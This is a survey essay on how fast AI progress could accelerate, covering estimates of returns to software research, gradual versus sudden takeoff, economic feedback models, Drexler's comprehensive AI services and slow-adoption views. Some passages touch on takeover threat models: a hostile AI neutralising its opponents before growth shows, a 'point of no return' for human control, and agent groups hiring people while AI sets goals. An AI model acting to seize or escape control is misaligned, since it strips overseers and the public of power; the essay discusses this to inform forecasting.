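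Earlier work gave similar results. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveyed the methods and applied them to several kinds of software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, puts the returns found in that paper at around 1.25. Forethought reports central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 0.8 for computer chess. Chess has by far the best data, because the ratings of chess programs give a continuous record of progress. Its estimate below 1 is therefore some evidence against an explosion, although chess programs have little in common with language models.

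Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without counting papers. By their figures, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year from 2022 to 2025 and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient to train each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and staff one-third, which puts *r* just under 1.

There are good reasons to think that the true value is higher than such estimates:

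- A count of language-model papers leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique called residual connections that owes a lot to work on computer vision.
- OpenAI's staff and spending leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly. Including it would mean that less growth in effort had produced the same progress.
- Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's main training run, such as better ways of using tools.
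- A huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one. If so, making AI more capable adds more to research than the equation allows.

Other problems, by contrast, suggest that *r* is lower than these studies estimate. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the progress they credit to software may have depended on it. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small ones, so researchers with a fixed stock of chips might have benefited much less from it. Ho and Whitfill add that "intelligence" has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so *r* would be lower if it were measured by intelligence instead.

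The largest correction also concerns chips. If computing power for experiments accounts for two-thirds of research output and stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill's estimates shrink to a third of their size and all fall below 1. Their estimate for language models, for example, drops from 1.9 to about 0.6. The case for an explosion therefore depends on AI researchers finding ways to learn more from the same experiments, or from fewer.

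No one has tested the equation under the conditions of an explosion, either. Economists designed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel. Taken literally, it implies that enough copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, could make unlimited progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill conclude that better statistics on the existing data won't settle much. They would rather run experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

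### Separating efficiency from capability

Most of these estimates measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mainly uses the power needed to run a model. It also drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, because that assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford.

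In his model, efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, research is still held up by the tasks that people must do, and if only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. AI doesn't have to automate every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough.

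Capability appears to be improving fast enough for an explosion, with estimated returns of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Efficiency is close to the threshold. It grew about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and capability and efficiency both met the threshold in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the data are noisy and come from the past. His model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

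The result depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all his other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten, so better measurements could change the result a great deal.

Returns of 1.07 would also make the explosion very slow. In Chan and colleagues' equation, with λ set to 1 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, progress would need more than seven years and about 50 doublings to reach ten times its starting pace. Software might well reach its limits before then. At values this close to 1, the boost that AI gives to research at the moment of full automation matters more than the acceleration afterwards.

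### How large the burst could be

Even if *r* starts well above 1, it can't stay there, because physics limits how much useful work a given stock of chips can do. The size of the burst depends largely on where those limits lie. In Chan and colleagues' example, software becomes a thousand times better after nearly 18 months and a million times better about five weeks later. At today's pace, the thousandfold improvement would take almost four years and the millionfold improvement seven and a half. If software can improve only a thousandfold, the explosion stops after delivering less than four years' worth of software progress. Forethought thinks an explosion could plausibly continue over a very large range before slowing, but considers the distance to the limits extremely uncertain.

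Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) tried to estimate the size of the explosion in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* Their model combines the initial boost from automation, the returns to research and the distance to the limits of software. According to Tadepalli, their central value for *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They think it about 60% likely that the burst would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit more than ten years into that time. A year of progress here means overall progress at recent rates, including gains from more computing power, so software would have to improve enough to replace those gains too. The percentages are the two researchers' judgements, informed by a model whose inputs are all uncertain. On these estimates, the burst would probably be far faster than any AI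 progress so far, but much smaller than the unlimited growth in the equations.

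## The case for steady acceleration across the whole economy

An explosion driven by software alone would happen with a fixed stock of chips, mostly inside a few companies. Christiano, Hanson and several economists also think growth could become extremely fast, but they expect it to involve the whole economy. AI would do more and more ordinary work, the proceeds would pay for more chips and better AI, and people would notice the change well before the most powerful systems arrived.

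### Weaker systems come first

The main reason to expect steady acceleration is Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI will come first. He thinks the worse version would provide almost as much economic growth and military power. Suppose a company wants an AI that can run a research department unaided. It will probably first have one that gets stuck once a day and needs a person's help. With a few people hired to help, this earlier AI would provide most of the value of the unaided version, so it would already have changed the world by the time the unaided version arrived.

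Christiano answers many of the arguments for a sudden jump this way. If a fully general system could start work in any firm without adaptation, a slightly less general one would start earning earlier, with a little adaptation. If a developer could leap ahead by training a much larger model, somebody would probably have trained a medium-sized one first. He thinks this reasoning has a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Byrnes, who expects a jump, concedes in *Foom and Doom 1* that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. His examples of things people could have invented many years earlier include wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin.

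The more doubtful part of the argument is that the worse version would be nearly as useful. A bridge that spans nine-tenths of a river is easier to build than a complete one, but nobody can cross it. Christiano takes the comparison with chimpanzees seriously for the same reason. But since developers, unlike evolution, select for usefulness, he thinks the AI just before a fully general one would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else if it had existed in 2018.

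This disagreement affects which preparations make sense. If Christiano is right, AI will already have transformed the world by the time people make the most important decisions about it. On the opposing view, they may have to make those decisions in a world much like that of 2018, except that one project is about to overtake everyone else.

### Why one project might not run away with it

Christiano's argument is about the order in which AI systems will arrive. Much of Hanson's is about who will have them, and a central question in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky was whether one project could get far ahead of the others.

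Hanson sees ability as a large collection of separate tools and a lot of accumulated knowledge. A project that improves one tool gets better at a few things. To get better at everything, it would have to improve a huge number of tools, most of which other people are working on too. Total ability should then grow much as an economy does, through many innovations that each make a small difference.

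A leading firm also has trouble keeping its discoveries to itself, because rivals can hire its staff, study its products and copy what works. Hanson finds the same pattern in past accelerations. Farming and industry each brought far faster growth than anything before. Both arose across whole societies as many people built on one another's inventions, and no single workshop industrialised alone and then outgrew the rest of the world.

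Language models are mixed evidence for Hanson's view. One training method gives a single system skills in many fields, which suggests that ability depends less on separate, specialized tools than he supposed. But the method requires an enormous amount of human writing, so he seems to have been right about the importance of accumulated knowledge.

His point about leaks also depends on the speed of progress. If progress became ten times faster and copying didn't, a rival six months behind would lack five years' worth of advances at today's pace, instead of half a year's. The blog Planned Obsolescence describes an extreme case in which a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology. Leaks can therefore keep a moderate acceleration widely shared, but they do much less to stop the leader from pulling far ahead during a very fast one.

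### Most of the value is in ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect a "general automation explosion", in which AI takes over ordinary jobs across the economy and growth accelerates because so much work is automated. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue against the heads of the leading AI companies, who tend to describe AI's benefits mainly in terms of science. Their forecast also differs from the standard story, which *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a critique of their essay, describes as an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial explosion.

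The argument begins with how much research has contributed to growth so far. American labour productivity has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Private research and development (R&D) accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and publicly funded research for about the same, so research explains roughly a fifth of the total. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Much of the rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

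Labour matters more to economic output than R&D does. Epoch AI estimates that 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, probably five times the effect of 1% more R&D. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour. Replacing workers across the economy with AI would create a far larger economy, which could reinvest its output. Erdil and Barnett think growth might reach ten times today's rate or more.

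These numbers compare whole categories of work, but the comparison reverses for a small number of AI workers. AI labour equal to 1% of the workforce would raise output by about 0.6% if it did ordinary jobs. The same labour would equal about 20% of the research workforce. If 1% more research raises output by a fifth of 0.6%, or 0.12%, then 20% more would raise it by roughly 2.4%. This estimate is crude because research also needs equipment and takes time to raise output. But it suggests that the first AI workers might be most useful in research, and that ordinary jobs would become the better use once AI labour was plentiful and the returns to extra research had fallen. Erdil and Barnett reply that the firm doing the research captures little of the benefit, so companies would send AI to ordinary jobs even if research were worth more to society.

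They also doubt that AI could automate research before most other work. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job need nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of those six is among the five most important. The remaining tasks involve things like handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do the whole job could already do many routine jobs.

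Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, so Chan and colleagues expect automation to reach them early. Epoch AI's argument is much stronger against the idea that AI will automate all of science first than against the idea that it will automate AI research first. Against the second idea, Erdil and Barnett rely mainly on the need for experiments. If better algorithms require more experiments and those experiments require more chips, progress will eventually depend on chip production, which AI could speed up only by spreading through the semiconductor industry and the industries that supply it.

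### From output to chips and back to AI

Better AI raises output, higher output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI better still. Planned Obsolescence argues that on the "slow" view, AI progress speeds itself up only once AI and robots have also automated the physical work, including chip manufacturing. People would see the physical signs before any AI could do all of a scientist's thinking, but the world would become unrecognisable within a few years of that point.

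Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when these loops are strong enough to keep progress accelerating. Chips and data no longer count as outside inputs, because AI's own earnings pay for them. In simplified notation, the condition is

u × s / (1 − d) + y × t + y × s × e / (1 − d) > 1

Each letter stands for the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%:

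- *s* is the rise in AI ability from more efficient algorithms.
- *u* is the rise in the pace of algorithmic improvement from greater AI ability.
- *d* is the rise in that pace from better existing algorithms, and must be below 1.
- *y* is the rise in output from greater AI ability.
- *t* is the rise in AI ability from more training chips and data.
- *e* is the rise in the pace of algorithmic improvement from more chips for experiments and for running AI researchers.

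The first term represents the software loop, in which better AI finds better algorithms. The second represents spending AI's earnings on training chips and data, which improve AI even without better algorithms. The third represents spending those earnings on chips for research. The condition assumes that investment in chips and data rises in proportion to output.

To use invented numbers, if *d* is 0, *s* is 1 and *u* is 0.6, the software loop has a strength of 0.6 and fades on its own. If *y* and *t* are 0.5 and *e* is 0.4, the second term adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.2. The total is 1.05, just enough for progress to keep accelerating. If AI made no money, *y* would be 0 and the total would fall back to 0.6. So an economy could have an explosion even if its software loop were too weak to produce one alone.

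"Output" in this condition can mean the output of a country or the revenue of one AI company. A company that earns more can buy more chips and train better models while national statistics barely move, and Cunningham and colleagues think it self-evident that this is already happening. This makes economic feedback less likely to come with ample warning, because a few rich firms could accelerate well ahead of everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower. They also consider the possibility that AI becomes excellent at improving algorithms but not much better at most paid work, which would speed up AI research but not the economy.

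*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In one simple simulation, where AI does all software research but only 5% of the tasks in other sectors, output would become infinite within six years if nothing outside the model stopped it.

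*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same work, also considers AI that automates an equal share of tasks in every sector. Explosive growth then requires automating just 13% of tasks. Automating 8% is enough to double the long-run growth rate, so the step from moderately faster growth to explosive growth is fairly small. Automating a task in chip research counts for about ten times as much as automating one in making final goods, because diminishing returns have been much milder in hardware.

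The 13% figure assumes that work AI can't do never limits total output, so it isn't a forecast. If that work does limit output, each additional AI worker adds less, and growth tapers off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. The economists consider such bottlenecks important. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to reach very high growth.

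Research automation may not be necessary for a large change. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production alone, so that machines can make more machines, would have a dramatic effect on growth. This condition is demanding because machines would need to do every job in the production chain, including mining the ore and repairing the factory.

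### How much warning output would give

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects to measuring takeoff by world output. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. AI's abilities speed up growth only after firms have put them to use. A hostile AI would only have to neutralise its opponents, which might require different abilities and much less time than speeding up growth would.

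His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Someone waiting for the growth figures would have missed the change in who held power. He admits that there are probably other analogies, perhaps better ones, and doesn't claim that the point of no return must come first. Christiano still expects growth to come first, because he thinks firms will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies, leaving time for each generation to affect the economy before a substantially better one replaces it.

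Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by whether smaller failures come first, whether people recognise the danger and whether power remains spread among many groups. These criteria are closer to what people want to know, but much harder to measure. Planned Obsolescence suggests tracking how much progress physical technologies like batteries and robotics make in one calendar year, counted in years of progress at the old human pace. This measure has a similar weakness to output, because if AI improves mainly by rewriting its own software, physical technology may hardly change until AI is already far beyond people.

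Simple arithmetic also shows how late AI's effect could become clear in output statistics. Suppose again that AI substitutes perfectly for people, and that the work it can do grows tenfold a year while human work stays constant. Two years before AI matches all human work, it adds only 1% to output, and it has raised growth over the preceding year by less than a percentage point, which could be mistaken for an ordinary boom. Output then grows by 9% the next year and 82% the year after. People watching the statistics would have about a year's clear warning, minus the publication delay.

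Christiano's main reply is that AI and people will work together and produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone. An AI that can write a report but can't find out what the client wants would earn nothing as an independent business, but it could be very valuable when combined with a consultant who talks to clients. The table compares perfect substitution with an illustrative case in which AI and people can replace each other fairly easily but not perfectly. If *H* is what people could produce alone and *A* is what AI could produce alone, total output in the second case is (√*H* + √*A*)², which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2.

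| AI's stand-alone output over the year, relative to people's | Growth with perfect substitution | Growth with some complementarity |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 14% |
| From 1% to 10% | 9% | 43% |
| From 10% to 100% | 82% | 131% |

If AI and people complement each other to some degree, growth is already well above normal three years before AI matches people. Christiano thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that one kind of complementarity, in which AI handles short tasks and people connect them into long projects, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.

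A critic replied that the value AI adds by working alongside people is small enough to ignore, because the slow human steps limit it. If AI does half the steps in a job instantly, each worker can at most double their output. If it does 90%, they can at most increase it tenfold, and if it does everything, this limit disappears. So early AI can be worth a lot, as Christiano says, but the largest gains may come when people are no longer part of the process.

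Christiano has become less confident that takeoff will count as slow by his own doubling test. He put the probability of fast takeoff at about 30% in 2018 and later raised it to 40–50%, partly because AI's economic output seemed to be more than tripling each year. But almost all of that probability is on scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gives less than 10% to scenarios in which AI jumps almost instantly from minor importance to dominance.

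### Revenue as an earlier test

AI revenue could help distinguish gradual from sudden takeoff long before total output does. Christiano expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a sudden jump expect less revenue before it but rarely say how much, so he spreads their prediction evenly over the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $1 billion, his guess for 2023, would rule out a third of that range and shift the odds towards gradual takeoff by a factor of 1.5. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out two-thirds of the range and raise that factor to 3.

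Byrnes replies that Christiano has no right to assign him this prediction, because Byrnes's view is about a different kind of algorithm and doesn't imply how much language models will earn first. He also considers $1 billion unsurprising, because translation alone is supposedly a $60 billion industry and computers have long been able to do some of it. Christiano answers that Byrnes must still expect language models to stop short of transforming the economy, and should say roughly where he expects them to stop.

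AI revenue of $1 billion is weak evidence either way, because almost everyone should have expected it. Revenue in the trillions would be much harder to reconcile with a sudden jump from a minor technology, even if the final and most powerful systems used a different algorithm.

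## The case for many limited systems before any general one

Christiano and Hanson expect AI to transform the economy largely by doing ordinary work, which consists of separate tasks, so many limited systems might be able to do it between them. Eric Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that very advanced AI will arrive this way. He expects developers to build systems that each do a bounded task, and these systems together to surpass people at most kinds of work before any single system does. By Karnofsky's definition, such a collection could be transformative even if nobody built a general system.

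Drexler's claim about the order of events is compatible with very fast progress. He thinks AI will increasingly automate AI research, and he calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion.

### AI as a set of services

Drexler uses "service" to mean anything that performs a task on request. Google Translate, for example, takes in text and returns a translation, which completes the task. Drexler starts with something people want done and asks which combination of systems could do it, whereas Good and Bostrom started with a very intelligent machine and asked how it would behave. Complicated services can call on simpler ones, and some services only coordinate others.

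Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, a set of services that keeps growing until it covers practically everything people can do. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), "comprehensive" fills the role that "general" has in AGI.

The set of AI services keeps growing because developing a new service is itself a service. Drexler assumes that AI will eventually automate or speed up every human task, which would include the parts of AI research that people still do. The conclusion depends on this assumption, but the argument does show that an intelligence explosion wouldn't need a general system. AI research involves designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and much else. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires an AI that is good at everything.

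Drexler describes stable systems that build other stable systems, rather than a single machine that rewrites itself, as in the classic story. He has practical reasons for separating the builder from the product. A translation program would gain nothing from including the machinery for developing AI. A central developer can also pool the experience of a fleet of self-driving cars, which may cover millions of miles a day, and test each new version before releasing it.

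Drexler expected human insight to stay important for some time. In 2019, automated searches could find better network designs only within a range of options a person had defined. He thought people would gradually shift from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

### How the services would handle a new task

A person can learn an unfamiliar job, but a collection of limited systems needs another way to handle new work. Drexler proposes a series of fallbacks, each slower and more expensive than the last.

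Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of this space like a tile, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can do yet. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products in a similar way, as lists of numbers. If each list is scaled to a length of 1, multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results measures their similarity. A task at (0.8, 0.6) and a service at (0.6, 0.8) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For the same task, a service at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0. Real lists have tens to thousands of entries, but computers can search them quickly. He cites an algorithm that the retailer Alibaba uses to recommend products, which finds the closest matches among more than ten million lists in milliseconds.

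Suppose a space agency wants software that warns a Mars rover about loose sand. In Drexler's scheme, its request would go through up to four steps:

1. A service turns the request into a description that others can match. It needs vision, it concerns Martian scenery, its output is a warning, and it must run quickly on a small computer.
2. A search finds the nearest existing service, perhaps one that spots soft ground in deserts on Earth. The agency might use it as it is or have it trained further on Martian images.
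3. If nothing is close enough, a broader service trains a new system for the task. This is called metalearning, because the broader service has learned how to learn tasks of a certain kind. The first customer pays for it in data, computing power and waiting time.
4. If no known training method works, AI research services search for a new network design, training algorithm or data set.

Other services would clarify the agency's requirements, test the new service and monitor it in use. The next customer with a similar problem could then find that service at the second step.

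Drexler considers the whole collection a general intelligence because it can take on an indefinitely wide range of new tasks. The scheme works best when data are plentiful and success is easy to recognise. The rover software would need pictures of sand that has trapped rovers, but very few exist, and searching existing services would not supply more.

### General ability from many agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind update this picture for language models in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that general ability may first appear in a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is general. An agent here is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, often with tools such as a search engine.

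Their example is a financial report that no single agent in the group could produce. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find company filings and market news. A third extracts figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The coordinator then combines the results into a report.

Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to favour such networks. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, and even if the best general models become much cheaper, a specialised one may still cost slightly less. Whether the specialised one is worth building depends on how many tasks it will do. Suppose a general agent costs $1 per task, a specialised one costs 10 cents, and building the specialised one costs $90,000. It pays for itself after 100,000 tasks. If the prices per task fall to 10 cents and 5 cents, it pays for itself only after 1.8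 million. Cheap general models would therefore displace specialised ones from all but the most common tasks, unless they also made specialised models much cheaper to build.

The agents also need to find one another and exchange work. Companies have published standards for this, including the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. Tomašev and colleagues think such standards may matter as much as the agents' skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general ability will come later.

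The patchwork could also become general suddenly if thousands of agents already had the necessary skills and a better coordinator combined them. This resembles the overhang argument for a sudden jump, except that the unused resource is skills rather than chips. People might not notice the change, because tests of individual agents would miss it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no member can do alone. Such a group could also include people, who might be hired for physical work or expert advice while AI chose the goals and coordinated the effort.

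Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take a stronger view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They call the idea of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" and expect intelligence to grow like a city. In their account, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let people build on the knowledge of past generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member fully understood. For example, a Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

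Evans and colleagues also have evidence from reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produce something like a debate among several points of view. The researchers deliberately strengthened this pattern and report that it causes part of the models' advantage on hard problems. Training that rewarded only accurate reasoning also made the pattern more common.

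These debates happen inside a single model, however, so they are at least as good evidence that one general system can supply its own variety of views. The historical argument is stronger, and it fits the view that humans succeeded through culture rather than individual brainpower. But Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean the rise of a new kind of collective intelligence, which they say has already begun. They don't estimate whether it would compress years of AI progress into months.

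### Whether one general agent would win

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an AI limited to informing people will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than one that acts on its own. He thinks all problems are ultimately problems of learning by trial and error, which favours an AI that can act and learn how to learn. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the simpler commercial argument that AI companies are building agents because their users want them.

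This objection is strong against a world in which people approve every step, but much weaker against Drexler's, because some of his services are agents. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own, but only to reach an address. To refute Drexler, a critic has to show that one agent with broad abilities would outperform a team of limited ones.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argues that Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He uses his own essay as an example of the second problem. While writing it, he kept an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revised it as he went and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and another write about them.

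Each handoff between services can lose something important. If this happened in 5% of handoffs, a task with ten handoffs would be completed without any loss only about 60% of the time, unless another service caught the mistakes. A single agent that keeps everything in memory avoids this problem.

Ngo accepts that a powerful AI might have specialised parts, as a brain does. He objects to requiring that people know what each part is for, because systems trained as a whole already tend to beat those assembled from human-designed parts. Many services would also need the same faculties, so sharing them in one system would be more efficient. The service that assigned work to the others would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it a lot like a general agent.

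Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this coordinator into limited services too. Drexler has evidence that dividing the work is efficient. One translation network contained thousands of small "expert" networks, and a manager passed each fragment of a sentence to several of them. The experts developed specialities during training, without anyone assigning them. But this also supports Ngo, because training produced a better division of labour than engineers had planned.

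Ngo disagrees with Drexler mainly about the later stages of AI development. He is broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services will be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single superhuman system exists. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. If that happened across the professions, it might well count as transformative.

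### Drexler's expectations and the agents of 2026

Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default" and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all of human knowledge. He pointed out that separate networks recognised faces, translated languages, played Go and predicted the properties of molecules. But within a few years, broadly trained language models had displaced many systems built for a single task, such as translation.

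Broad training worked because skills overlap. A model that knows some chemistry is better at translating a chemistry textbook. Drexler saw that broad knowledge would improve translation, but he expected developers to optimise such a system for translation alone. Developers found it more practical to train one model on almost everything and adapt it afterwards with extra training, instructions and tools. They can still build specialised products from that general model.

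| What Drexler expected in 2019 | How it compares with AI in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Different kinds of task need different networks | Largely wrong for language and code, but still right for some scientific and game-playing systems |
| Coordinators divide large tasks among narrower systems | Right about the division of work, but the workers are often copies of one general model |
| Developers automate AI research bit by bit, without a machine that rewrites itself | Right so far |
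| Advanced services arrive before a general system | Right so far, though one model now provides many of the services |
| General agents that modify themselves offer little extra value | Untested, but demand for general-purpose agents is stronger than he suggested |

The agent products that Evans and colleagues describe only partly fit Drexler's picture. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for building multi-purpose agents that stay active on a computer, and Moltbook is a social network where agents interact. An agent can also make copies of itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine their answers. Drexler expected this coordination, but a multi-purpose agent that stays active is much less bounded than a translation service.

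The shared model also makes this path less gradual. When thousands of services run on the same model, a better version can improve most of them within weeks, so abilities in many fields could rise together even if every system is sub-general. If each service had its own network, as Hanson's view of ability as many separate tools would suggest, each would improve at its own pace.

### A limited system that starts an explosion

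AI research may be one of the first limited tasks that AI masters, partly because, as Chan and colleagues point out, many of its results are easy to score. An AI can rewrite a program, run it and find out within minutes whether it is faster and still gives the right output. This quick feedback makes trial and error far more effective than it is in business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a strategy was any good.

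Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" ability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" ability, which raises economic output. Algorithmic progress keeps accelerating without more researchers or chips if

d + u × s > 1

As in the condition for the whole economy, *d* is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of improvement, and *u* × *s* is the strength of the software loop, which here depends only on narrow ability. Because broad ability doesn't appear in the condition, an AI could be very bad at running a shop or treating patients and still keep algorithms improving faster and faster.

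For progress in broad ability to accelerate too, the condition is

d + u × s + w > 1

Here *w* describes how the gain in broad ability from better algorithms changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if each further improvement adds less than the last. This could happen if AI already had everything it needed to surpass people at optimising algorithms but lacked the data to surpass them in other practical fields.

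Suppose, with invented numbers, that *d* is 0, *u* is 1.2, *s* is 1 and *w* is −0.3. The first total is 1.2, so algorithmic progress accelerates, but the second is 0.9, so progress in broad ability slows. After ten doublings, when algorithms are about a thousand times more efficient, they improve four times as fast as at the start, which people inside an AI company would see as an explosion. Broad ability still improves, but only half as fast as at the start, so the company's customers would notice progress slowing.

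In reality the boundary would be less sharp. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would plausibly include most tasks that are easy to check, such as much of mathematics and programming. The economic effects would be real but extremely uneven. By their rough calibration, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening.

### Why a burst might stall

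Even a narrow explosion may not last. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of model training than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts" that fade when the less improved parts start to limit progress.

Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each costing $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Making it ten times as efficient cuts the total from $100 million to $55 million, which raises efficiency by 82%. A further tenfold gain cuts the total to $50.5 million and raises efficiency by only 9%. The total never falls below $50 million, however good AI becomes at the second process. Progress picks up again only if AI learns to improve the first.

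A burst can also end because the algorithms AI is improving are already close to their limits. Kernels, for example, are the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on a chip. If they already use 50% of the chip's capacity, perfecting them would only double their speed. Other algorithms have become many times more efficient and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the largest early gains will come where results are easy to check, such as running a finished model more efficiently or getting better answers out of it. New network designs are harder to evaluate. A company might therefore see a dramatic acceleration, expect it to continue, and then find that it had mostly used up the easy improvements. It could also wrongly assume that the acceleration was about to end, when the gains might have made AI good enough to start on the parts that had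 held it back.

### How a narrow explosion could spread

Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that progress on easily checked tasks will eventually lead to progress on tasks that are harder to check and matter more to the wider economy. In Drexler's scheme, one way this could happen is that AI becomes excellent at AI research and people then ask it to build systems for law, medicine or logistics. It wouldn't need to know anything about these fields at the start, just as the developers of a translation program don't need to speak all its languages.

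Those systems would still need something to learn from. The automated researcher could invent algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, or build realistic simulations in which other AIs could practise. If such methods worked in most fields, AI that began with narrow research skills could become good at nearly everything soon after the explosion started. But some knowledge, such as how patients fare five years after a treatment, may come only from doing the work and waiting for the results, however good the automated researcher is.

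## The case for decades of slow adoption

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But they expect this to take decades, because people and institutions will have to change too. They think much of the economy has delays like the wait to see how patients fare after a treatment. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did.

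Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter they named after their essay, they said they were puzzled that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new readers.

### Four stages between a model and the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. The last column of the table draws on several of their essays and talks.

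| Stage | Example from software | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| New methods | Language models that write code | AI may have to learn some abilities from experience in the world, and others, such as creativity, are hard to test |
| Products | Coding agents | A product has to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn how to supervise agents | People need time to learn new tools and change their habits |
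| Reorganisation | Perhaps each team has its own custom software | Firms, laws and professions have to change, often together |

A capable model can still make a poor product if it is unreliable. In a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gives the example of an agent with 70% accuracy. If it always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm can hand over those tasks and keep the rest. But if it fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, somebody has to check everything. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistency and a model's ability to recognise its own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. Unreliability may be the least permanent of the obstacles, since developers can work on it directly.

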